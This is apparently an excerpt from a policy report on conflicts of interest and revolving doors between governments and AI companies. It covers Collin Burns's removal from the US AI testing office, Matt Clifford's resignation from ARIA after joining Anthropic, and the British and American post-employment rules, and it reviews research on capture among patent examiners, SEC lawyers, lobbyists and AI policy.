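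Congress has considered making the office more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June, would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Under the bill, a president would find it harder to close the office but could still remove its director. A larger draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorize $100 million. It had little chance of passing in that Congress because most Democrats objected to its limits on state AI laws.

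### Investors in the White House

Burns's treatment looks harsher beside that of Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the venture capitalists who shaped much of Trump's AI policy. The Associated Press observes that their expertise was in technology investment, not the technical evaluation of models. Sacks stayed for more than a year. As a special government employee, he could keep an outside job, and in November 2025 Roytburg still referred to Craft Ventures as Sacks's firm.

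Neither Sacks nor Krishnan appears to have lost a post over his business ties. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Sacks left in March 2026 because he had used up the 130 days that his status allowed. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Trump has since asked that council for a report on AI's risks. Krishnan planned to leave in June, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, as carrying on their work.

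If Ball is right about the stock, Burns had given up his main financial interest in Anthropic before he started. An investor who keeps a stake in technology companies can have a more direct conflict of interest than a former employee who has sold his shares. How serious that conflict is depends on what the investor holds and which decisions he stays out of.

The administration's best defence is that the jobs were different. A president may reasonably want political advisers who share his views, and everyone knows that they speak for him. The head of a testing office has to persuade rival companies that the results are fair, so a stricter standard makes sense. But the administration did not apply that standard to everyone in the office. It kept Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI, had long ties to Open Philanthropy and had drawn far more public criticism than Burns. This suggests that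 the administration objected to Anthropic in particular, rather than to industry experience or a background in AI safety.

The episode also complicates the capture hypothesis. A former Anthropic researcher got the top job, as critics of the network would predict, but neither the company nor its allies could keep him there for a full week. Two months later, the same department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models.

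### Did the removal protect independence?

The White House's best argument for removing Burns is the need to test Mythos. If he had taken part, Anthropic's competitors could have dismissed any favourable result, and officials who distrusted the company's culture certainly would have. If he had stepped aside, CAISI would have lost its director for its most important test, much as it later lost Christiano for all model evaluations when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Selling shares would not have solved the problem, because it doesn't end friendships or change beliefs. On this view, the Commerce Department was wrong to choose Burns, and correcting the mistake in the first week did less harm than waiting for a disputed result.

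However, a testing office is independent only if its staff can reach an unwelcome finding without losing their jobs. Burns had not reached any finding, and the White House reportedly removed him because of its fight with Anthropic. His successors therefore have reason to think that a good result for Anthropic could be riskier for them than a bad one. That would also be a bias, and it would be harder to see than one from a previous job. The removal also makes recruitment harder. Many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked at the companies that build them, and they now know that they could give up stock and move house for a government job, then lose it within days.

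There is some evidence that CAISI's staff were not intimidated. According to the Daily Signal, Anthropic said in June that CAISI researchers had tested the company's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the staff were willing to support a company that their own department was restricting. But this is Anthropic's account of their opinion, and outsiders cannot check it against the test results because of the publication halt.

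Mythos had alarmed security officials, and they would probably have wanted more control over testing no matter who ran CAISI. It would therefore be unfair to blame everything that followed on Burns's removal. His technical knowledge might have helped him argue more effectively for the office in June, or his Anthropic background might have made him useless in a dispute about Anthropic.

Even so, the White House had better options than removing Burns. Britain had dealt with a similar problem by having Ian Hogarth sell his Anthropic shares on published terms. The Commerce Department could have required Burns to sell any remaining shares, put a deputy in charge of tests on Anthropic's models for a year or two, and applied the same rule to people from OpenAI, Google and xAI. If officials thought this would leave him with too little to do, they could have said so and chosen someone else before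 he started. A published rule would have protected the office from both Anthropic's influence and the White House's anger at Anthropic, while the removal addressed only the influence.

Congressional inquiries may reveal more about Burns's removal. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists ties between the White House and industry among the subjects lawmakers have promised to examine. Committees could ask whether anyone reviewed Burns's conflicts of interest before the White House asked him to resign, and what reason officials gave him.

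## Matt Clifford and other moves from government to AI companies

The White House reportedly removed Collin Burns because he had come from Anthropic. Five months later, in September 2026, Matt Clifford set off a dispute in Britain by joining the company while still chairing a public research agency that is one of its customers. He had helped create the British AI taskforce and had written the government's plan for AI. He announced his resignation from the agency within a week. Nobody has accused him of wrongdoing, and he came from start-up investing, not effective altruism. His case is therefore weak evidence about the AI safety network, but it exposed a gap in the rules on leaving office. Those rules mostly limit lobbying for a year or two, and in Britain they do not seem to have covered him.

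### From start-ups to Downing Street

Clifford co-founded and ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies. In July 2022 ministers made him the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with £800 million of public money, according to Computer Weekly's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency gets CEO and chairman*. The following year he advised the new AI taskforce and became one of Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. On 8 November he told MPs that he would finish the summit post that Friday and go "back to private sector life", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), though he kept the ARIA chair.

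Clifford also told the MPs that AI companies could not adequately test their own models for the most serious security risks, because they lacked the state's knowledge of cyber and biological threats. He expected competition to push them to release models early. At the summit, nine developers had agreed to let governments test their next models before release. This voluntary promise was less of a burden than a law would have been, but testing could still delay their products, so the agreement does not look like a favour to the industry.

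His next role focused more on helping the industry grow. He wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Keir Starmer's Labour government, and in January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on carrying it out. The official announcement, *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*, listed policies to expand the British AI sector among his duties. The post was unpaid. A minister described it as a direct appointment and said that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed to published safeguards (Parallel Parliament, *Matt Clifford*, 2025). He left in July 2025.

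The plan led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. This is why Clifford's later move to Anthropic annoyed people who did not object to his record. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now compete against a superbly connected lobbyist who was meant to champion them against American dominance.

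### Keeping the ARIA chair

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. In a letter to Parliament, the science minister said that his department, the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, then considered whether Clifford could stay at ARIA and settled on safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would step back from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

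Clifford's move to Anthropic became public on 2 September. The Stack reported that, as managing director of international affairs, he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, in a policy team of 70. He argued that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for a say in the technology.

ARIA also had a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* credits this to the business site Sifted. Anthropic told Sifted that Clifford had taken no part in the commercial discussions and could not see them. ARIA's executives had handled them with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall". Even if the wall worked, the chair of a public body would be working for one of its suppliers.

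Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. She also asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal (stepping back from the relevant decisions) to resolve.

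Recusal was poorly suited to Clifford's job at ARIA. Stepping back from everything that might affect Anthropic would have kept him out of a large part of ARIA's work, but if he had stepped back only from its dealings with Anthropic, he could still have seen research plans that would interest any AI company.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The Next Web noted that the same facts fit both accounts, and that nobody had alleged anything improper.

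He agreed to stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. For those two months, the department imposed stricter terms than it had in August:

- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
- Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly through the wider AI sector.
- He could not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
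- If Anthropic took a public position that might conflict with his duties at ARIA, he had to raise it.
- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

In August, officials had accepted looser terms for an appointment with no announced end date. The tighter terms for a two-month handover suggest that the August terms were inadequate, although the department may also have been responding to bad publicity. McDonald expressed confidence in the new safeguards but asked officials to look for ways the department could handle conflicts of interest better.

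His letter of 18 September answered Onwurah's questions about safeguards, but not her question about when recusal is not enough. It also did not include the August assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, had asked for that assessment in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He also asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves from senior policy jobs to technology companies. He set a deadline of 11 September, but the department does not appear to have published a reply.

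There is also no public record of when Clifford and Anthropic began talking about the job. McDonald's account starts on 31 July, when Clifford already intended to go. In the United States, the date would be central to any inquiry, because section 208 bars officials from taking part in matters that would affect a company they are negotiating with for a job.

### Sunak and the British rules

Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover jobs that ministers, civil servants and special advisers (political appointees who work for ministers) take after leaving government. Departments handle most applications from the two lower grades of senior civil servant, and DSIT published summaries of its decisions. Until 2025, ministers and the most senior officials applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). The committee could delay a job or attach conditions to it, but could not veto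 it.

When Sunak applied to become a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic, ACOBA considered whether the job might look like a reward for his decisions in office, whether he held useful secrets, and whether Anthropic would gain unfair access to government (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). It was satisfied on the first point because the Cabinet Office knew of no decision by Sunak that was specific to Anthropic, and he had never met the company on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had attended one round table with him in May 2023.

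That round table may have mattered more than the committee's account suggests, because it appears to be the Downing Street meeting to which the New York Times traced the creation of the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic approached Sunak only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, so this does not make the job a reward. But a single meeting can have a large effect on policy, so the number of meetings is a poor measure of a company's influence.

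The committee was more concerned about Sunak's access to government. It concluded that any contact he initiated with the British government on Anthropic's behalf would look like lobbying, and it banned such contact for two years from his last day in office. During that time he also could not advise the company on government contracts or use his contacts to help it. The rules define lobbying as any communication with ministers, officials or advisers, "wherever it takes place", that aims to influence a decision, policy, contract or grant for an employer.

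The conditions still allowed Sunak to advise Anthropic's leaders on strategy, economics and geopolitics and be paid for it, though he said he would give the money to a charity that he and his wife had founded. They did not stop Anthropic's other staff from lobbying ministers, and they did not cover foreign governments. Only the ban on using privileged information had no end date.

The two years ran from July 2024, when Sunak left office, not from the start of his new job. ACOBA gave its advice 14 months later, in September 2025, so the main restrictions applied to his work at Anthropic for less than a year. A former official who waits two years before joining a company may never face these restrictions. George Osborne, a former chancellor who now works for OpenAI, left government in 2016.

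Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, also went to Anthropic. According to ACOBA's advice letter, *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025), he left Downing Street in May 2024 and took an external affairs job with the company a year later. The committee noted that his role as a special adviser had kept him out of contractual and commercial decisions. By October 2026 he was Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and he defended its safety record before a committee of MPs (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*).

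Anthropic has hired the prime minister who called the 2023 summit, his chief of staff and one of his two representatives for it. None of them came from the AI safety community. Critics of the company have a stronger case against these hires than against most of the appointments Senator Cruz complained about, because these people had real power and moved to a company their decisions affected. But the case is incomplete without evidence that any of them favoured Anthropic while in office.

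The government abolished ACOBA in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service recruitment, took over cases involving senior officials and special advisers, while the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over those involving ministers. The reform mainly changed who gives the advice, and the two-year limits remained. The government also said that former ministers who seriously broke the rules should repay their severance money. In February 2026 the commission handled an application from a former government digital chief who wanted to advise an AI trade body (Civil Service Commission, *Paid appointment with UKAI Trade Organisation Limited*, 2026).

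It also left a gap for people like Clifford. He chaired a public body and had advised the prime minister through a direct, unpaid appointment, so he was not a minister, civil servant or special adviser. McDonald wrote that officials had assessed Clifford's Anthropic job under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, but McDonald did not mention any limit on lobbying after November. Clifford's new job covers governments including Britain's. If Sunak's terms had applied to him from July 2025, he could not have lobbied the British government for Anthropic until July 2027.

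### What American law restricts

American law relies on criminal penalties instead of tailored advice. Section 207 of Title 18 sets fixed cooling-off periods, during which former officials may not make certain contacts with government. The table compares its main limits with Sunak's terms.

| Former official | Forbidden activity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, as a former British minister | Lobbying the British government or advising Anthropic on its contracts | Two years |
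| Any US executive-branch employee | Contacting the government for someone else about a specific contract, case or similar matter they worked on | Permanent |
| Any US executive-branch employee | The same, for matters under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior US official | Contacting their former agency for someone else to seek official action | One year |
| US cabinet member or equivalent | The same, plus contacting top officials across the executive branch | Two years |

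These bans apply to contact intended to influence the government. A former official can usually join an AI company the day after leaving government, plan its lobbying campaign and tell colleagues which officials to call, as long as someone else makes the calls. Stricter limits apply to work for foreign governments. The bans also exempt scientific or technological information supplied under an agency's procedures, which could help a former model tester brief old colleagues about a newly discovered danger.

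Biden's appointees had also signed an ethics pledge with longer limits, but Trump revoked the order behind it when he returned to office. Most of Biden's senior officials had left by January 2025, so their one-year bans under section 207 had ended by early 2026. Those who worked on a particular contract or case remain barred from contacting the government about it on someone else's behalf. But that permanent ban usually doesn't cover the rules and legislation that affect a whole industry, which are what AI companies most want to influence.

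### More than 100 former Biden officials

By August 2026, more than 100 senior officials from the Biden administration had gone to work in the AI industry, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). The project, an American watchdog group, searched for former executive-branch staff who worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. It judged seniority by job title and scope of work, then checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

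The total depends on a broad definition of the industry, which the Revolving Door Project took to include chipmakers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and investment firms with prominent stakes in AI start-ups, as well as developers. Its report, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counted 22 people at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir, although its text on Palantir mentions only two. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for at most about a third of the total.

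It is hard to tell whether 100 is a lot. A president fills about 4,000 political posts, and the project also counted some officials who were not political appointees, so the share who joined AI companies is probably a few percent. The project did not count, for comparison, how many of the same administration's officials went to banks or law firms, or how many officials from earlier administrations joined technology companies. AI companies have also grown quickly since 2021, and a growing industry hires more people from everywhere, including government.

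The count covers only one party because the project aims to discourage a future Democratic administration from bringing these people back. Companies recruit Republicans too. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his record at "the intersection of technology, public service, and governance".

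Still, the list shows what the companies wanted. The project's newsletter names 13 former officials at the four companies. Most have backgrounds in defence, security, diplomacy or chip subsidies, and none is described as having tested AI models. Katrina Mulligan, formerly of the Pentagon, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer helped set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now leads Anthropic's work with civilian agencies. These people know how agencies buy things and make decisions.

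In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also spent $3.53 million on its own federal lobbying and $1.54 million on outside firms, according to the project. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on its own lobbying and $660,000 on outside firms. Former officials can make that spending more effective even if they never contact their old agency.

### The few who had worked on AI safety

Elizabeth Kelly's move is more relevant to the dispute over AI safety specialists than almost any on the list. She directed the US AI Safety Institute, which had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reportedly joined Anthropic later in 2025 to lead work on uses of AI in areas such as education and health. The newsletter does not include her in its examples.

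Kelly's move to Anthropic is close to what the capture hypothesis predicts, since she ran a testing office and then went to work for a company whose models it had tested. But she had been a White House economic adviser before she ran the institute, not a safety researcher, so she did not come from the network that critics are concerned about. Her reported job is also not primarily lobbying. Nothing public suggests that she treated Anthropic leniently, though the institute published too little about individual models for outsiders to check.

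Tarun Chhabra fits the critics' account better. He worked at CSET, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, before joining Biden's National Security Council, and the Revolving Door Project lists him at Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. His government work concerned technology and national security more than model testing, and a security official with his experience would have appealed to any leading developer. Even so, critics or defenders who claim that nobody in this network moves from government to the staff of a linked company would be wrong.

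Other officials with safety experience took different paths. Paul Christiano joined an OpenAI oversight committee, while Geoffrey Irving planned to start a nonprofit. Darling pointed out that Dean Ball, who criticized the removal of Burns, went from advising the Trump administration to OpenAI. Ball, however, had worked on AI policy broadly. Some people do move from government safety work to AI companies, but the known cases are a small part of the overall movement.

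### Is it wrong to leave for a company?

Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, objected to Clifford's move in comments to the Guardian. He argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. A former adviser can do this without revealing a secret, just by knowing which minister is undecided or which objection officials have never been able to answer.

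The prospect of a job may also affect officials before they leave. ACOBA looked for signs of this in Sunak's case and found none. No comparable public assessment exists for Clifford's years as an adviser or Kelly's time at the institute.

But governments need experts who will serve for a few years and then leave. Many recruits to the British institute gave up far higher pay, and fewer would come if they could not return to AI companies. The Revolving Door Project concedes that some career officials may have lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cuts, but says there are plenty of jobs outside AI. That is true for lawyers and diplomats, but people who specialize in testing advanced models have far fewer choices, mainly universities and nonprofits.

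Former officials might also make companies behave better, because they understand governments' concerns and can explain them to colleagues who have never had to consider them. Clifford defended his move on similar grounds. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is statements by the people who moved and the companies that hired them. A case in which a former official persuaded a company to delay a model or accept an unwelcome rule would be much stronger evidence.

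The type of job matters more than the employer. A researcher who returns to a laboratory brings technical skill, while someone who returns to handle government relations brings contacts and inside knowledge of policy, which is what Brake and the Revolving Door Project fear. This distinction is already in Sunak's conditions, which let him advise Anthropic internally but not lobby for it. Similar conditions for unpaid advisers and the chairs of public bodies would have restricted the part of Clifford's job that caused the trouble, and the British institute would lose very few recruits as a result.

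## What research on other revolving doors has measured

An official's career can reveal a motive and an opportunity to favour somebody, but not what another person would have decided in the same job. Ben Buchanan helped design the chip export controls in one White House, and there is no comparable case with a different adviser. Selection adds to the problem, because a senator who already wants to limit chip sales is more likely to take a fellow who wants the same. The fellow's views and the senator's bill would then match even if the fellow never saw the bill. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to AI.

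Researchers in other fields have got closer to an answer by studying officials who make many similar decisions, only some of which affect a future employer. American patent examiners were more generous to the law firms that later hired them. But at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, lawyers who later joined firms that specialize in fighting the agency were tougher than their colleagues. Whether an AI testing institute is more like the patent office or the SEC depends on what its staff can give a company and why the company hires them.

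### Patent examiners

The US Patent and Trademark Office sends each application to a small specialist unit, where it goes more or less at random to an examiner. Supervisors are busy with their own cases and mostly approve the examiner's decision without much checking. Law firms handle most applications, and the cover sheet of each letter from the office names both the firm and the examiner. Many examiners later join one of these firms for much higher pay.

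Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms those examiners later joined. Because examiners dealt with many firms and firms dealt with many examiners, the researchers could adjust for generous examiners and for firms that write good applications. After both adjustments, examiners granted 12.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of about 8.5 percentage points. Simpler comparisons gave estimates of up to 17.6%.

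There could be an innocent explanation. An examiner might happen to see several good applications from a firm, come to admire it and apply for a job there. Four further results make this less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work. The difference was about 5 percentage points.
- The extra generosity to future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when firms were hiring.
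- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old university, which they had attended before they saw any applications. Examiners who stayed did not.
- Patents that went to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

The study's main weakness is that examiners choose whether to leave and where to go. Some factor specific to an examiner and a firm could still explain both why the examiner granted the firm's patents and why the firm hired the examiner, though that factor would also have to vary with the job market. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone struck a deal, since an examiner may just avoid annoying people they will soon ask for work.

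The researchers also do not recommend restricting patent examiners' moves to law firms, since restrictions might discourage talented people from joining the patent office. Patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents. These examiners seem to have made better decisions than their colleagues, except about firms they might join.

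### Securities lawyers

Officials can also improve their job prospects by being tough, because a firm that defends companies against the SEC may want a lawyer who has shown skill on the other side. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested this against the more familiar idea that lawyers go easy on cases to please future employers. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms.

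The researchers measured a lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. In cases with damages, lawyers who left for law firms won more than their colleagues, but the two groups did not differ on the other measures. The results were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose firms were at the 75th percentile of specialization in this work won 28% higher damages than those whose firms were in the middle of the range. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

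Some results suggested leniency. Among lawyers who went to specialist firms, those based in Washington, who had more access to senior SEC officials, had weaker results on some measures. So did those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. This pattern is consistent with some firms hiring for connections and others for skill.

The main weakness is that the data begin only after the SEC has filed a case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could help it most by never bringing charges, and the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge. The results are also averages, so they cannot rule out favoritism by any individual lawyer. Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers, apparently an early version of this one, to argue that the revolving door does not weaken enforcement. POGO replied in *Former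 SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that this kind of analysis may miss subtle effects.

A smaller test in the same research is more relevant to Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Collin Burns, who had all worked at AI companies before they entered or were due to enter government. Using 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers whom the SEC had hired from private law firms with the other lawyers in the study and found no systematic difference in toughness. A sample this small could easily miss a modest bias. The comparison is also imperfect because these lawyers came from law firms rather than from the companies on trial, whereas Burns would have overseen tests of Anthropic's own models. Still, the result is some evidence against assuming that officials go easy on the industry they came from.

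### Lobbyists and access

A former official can sell knowledge of how government works and access to the people who run it, and the two are hard to tell apart. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010) separated them by studying lobbyists who had been aides to a senator and were still lobbying when that senator left office. These lobbyists still knew how Congress worked but no longer had a connection to a serving senator, so any sudden fall in their revenue should reflect what clients were paying for the connection.

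Lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 show that when a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had been that senator's aides fell by an average of 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the typical former aide. The drop came within six months of the senator's exit, and revenue was still about 20% lower three years later. Lobbyists lost 36% if their senator had served on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator had served on Appropriations. There was no detectable loss if the senator had served on neither.

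Only 88 lobbyists in the sample had a former senator boss leave office. The main weakness is that the data cover what clients paid, not what they received. Clients may have been overpaying for meetings that changed nothing, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that clients got a return. The $182,000 is also not lost salary, because the researchers credited each lobbyist with the full value of any contract shared with colleagues.

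Research on SEC comment letters, in which the agency's staff question a company's filings, comes closer to measuring what clients gain. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings afterwards than companies that used other lawyers. Lawyers who had left the SEC recently, and so probably still knew people there, accounted for the result. But companies choose their own lawyers, and companies with the strongest cases or the most money may be more likely to hire former SEC lawyers.

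Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think cooling-off periods could make lobbying much less attractive to former officials, because a connection loses its value when the politician leaves office. This is compatible with Tabakovic and Wollmann's caution about restricting where people work, because a ban on contacting former colleagues, like the one Rishi Sunak accepted, limits the sale of access but would not stop a model tester from returning to research.

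### Influence without payment

None of these studies would detect an official who sincerely agrees with a company or a donor. James Kwak, a law professor, developed the idea of cultural capture in a 2013 chapter on why financial regulators had been lenient before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as similar to themselves, consider higher in status, or know socially. A bank examiner who respects bankers and meets them often may come to believe that what is good for banks is good for the economy, even without wanting a job at a bank.

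Status is the part of this theory that fits AI best. Officials who struggle to understand a model may defer to people who have built one, and some of those people are famous. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) suggests that experts' popularity on social media could itself lead to capture by making them more visible and persuasive to policymakers, but it does not establish how much this happens. Kwak's theory also covers social ties, and under it Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president would matter more than the size of any grant.

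Peter Haas, a political scientist, had earlier described similar networks much more favourably. In a 1992 article he called them epistemic communities, meaning networks of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Governments turn to these experts when uncertain, and the experts' influence grows as members take official posts. Haas had studied an international plan to clean up the Mediterranean and found that the governments in which environmental experts gained influence became its strongest supporters.

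Marine scientists in Mediterranean governments and AI safety specialists in the White House each believed a problem was serious, found jobs near the people who could act on it, and recommended action. Whether this counts as capture depends largely on whether they were right and whether anyone could have shown them they were wrong.

The AI safety community falls short of Haas's model on that second point. Its members broadly share values and a policy aim, but their agreed standards for evidence are weaker. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a future model will escape human control the way marine scientists could measure the pollution in a bay. In 2023, members of the House Science Committee complained that the field had not settled even its basic definitions. Without agreed tests, officials have to rely more on reputation, and Kwak expects trouble when they do. Advice based on tests of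 hacking ability deserves more trust than advice based on forecasts, because a model either completes a simulated attack or does not.

### Early research on AI policy

Research on capture in AI policy is still mostly descriptive. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, mainly in the United States. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff from think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

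| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The researchers' framework also included the revolving door, but it is not among the six channels that experts named most often. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas Senator Cruz expects large companies to write heavy rules for themselves.

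These are opinions from a small sample, and they predate most of the events in this report. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, whose own role in AI policy is disputed. The researchers count something as capture only if industry influence leads to a policy against the public interest. By that definition, a philanthropist who persuades officials to regulate AI companies has not captured anything, even if the policy is bad. Critics of Open Philanthropy who use the word "capture" need either a broader definition or evidence that the funder was acting for the companies.

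Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety evaluations to steer regulators towards voluntary commitments. In their account, a company first stresses that the science of testing is young, then argues that laws should wait for it to mature, and meanwhile offers its own tests and promises. Anthropic's chief executive made the second argument in 2024, when he cited the immaturity of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" on a California AI safety bill. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the people who run them are insincere. Both have ties to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre, so their criticism does not come from people who dismiss the field.

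They present examples and a theory but no measurement, and showing that voluntary testing delayed any law would require a comparison. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a similar claim about the US AI Safety Institute, treating its 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that government was following "industry-centered expertise". But the AI Safety Institute had no power to impose tests, so it could see the models before release only by agreement. Testing can also strengthen the case for rules, as when the results for Anthropic's Mythos model helped push a sceptical administration towards oversight.

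Other scholars fear the opposite outcome. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new laws written for AI would favour large incumbents, because regulators depend on industry for knowledge and large companies are better organized than the public. Dickinson also cites the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who wrote in 2016 that newer models of regulation tended to be "highly prone to capture". Both those who want more AI law and those who want less can therefore use the theory of capture to support their case, and settling the dispute requires evidence about particular rules.

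Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for influence in the ideas that people at Senate hearings took for granted, using 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, whose office had a Horizon fellow, led the subcommittee that held the hearings. This method can identify which assumptions were common at the hearings, but not whether they came from a company, a fellow or a newspaper. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, have mapped industry interference more widely and see AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

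The best quantitative work so far, by Tran and colleagues, examines the evidence outsiders cite when US agencies ask for comments on AI. The researchers were concerned that companies might overwhelm officials with technical material that only companies can produce. In November 2026 they reported on 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

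This does not fit easily with the idea that companies win through public comments by giving officials large amounts of research. They may not need to, since they have lobbyists and private meetings. The researchers could not measure whether any citation changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to a rule.

Tran and colleagues also found that 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of all self-citations (citations to their own organization's work). Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. The House Science Committee members had complained that AI safety research was "often self-referential". Some organizations in AI policy clearly do cite their own work often, but the habit is not limited to one side.

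### Institutes that test but cannot regulate

The British and American institutes test models but cannot license or ban them, or fine their developers. Only some of the mechanisms above could therefore apply to the institutes.

| Mechanism | What it needs | In an institute that only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trading a licence or a lower fine for a job | Legal power over the company | Impossible |
| Going easy on a likely employer | Discretion over work that affects the company | Possible in the choice of tests, the effort put into them and the wording of results |
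| Selling access | Former colleagues whose decisions matter to clients | Weak, unless other officials act on the results |
| Showing skill | Work that employers can see | Strong when results are public |
| Cultural capture | Shared identity, social ties or deference | Possible |
| Influence by an expert network | Uncertain officials who want advice | Likely, since advice is a large part of the job |
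| Testing as a substitute for law | A voluntary scheme that looks credible | Possible, even if every tester is honest |

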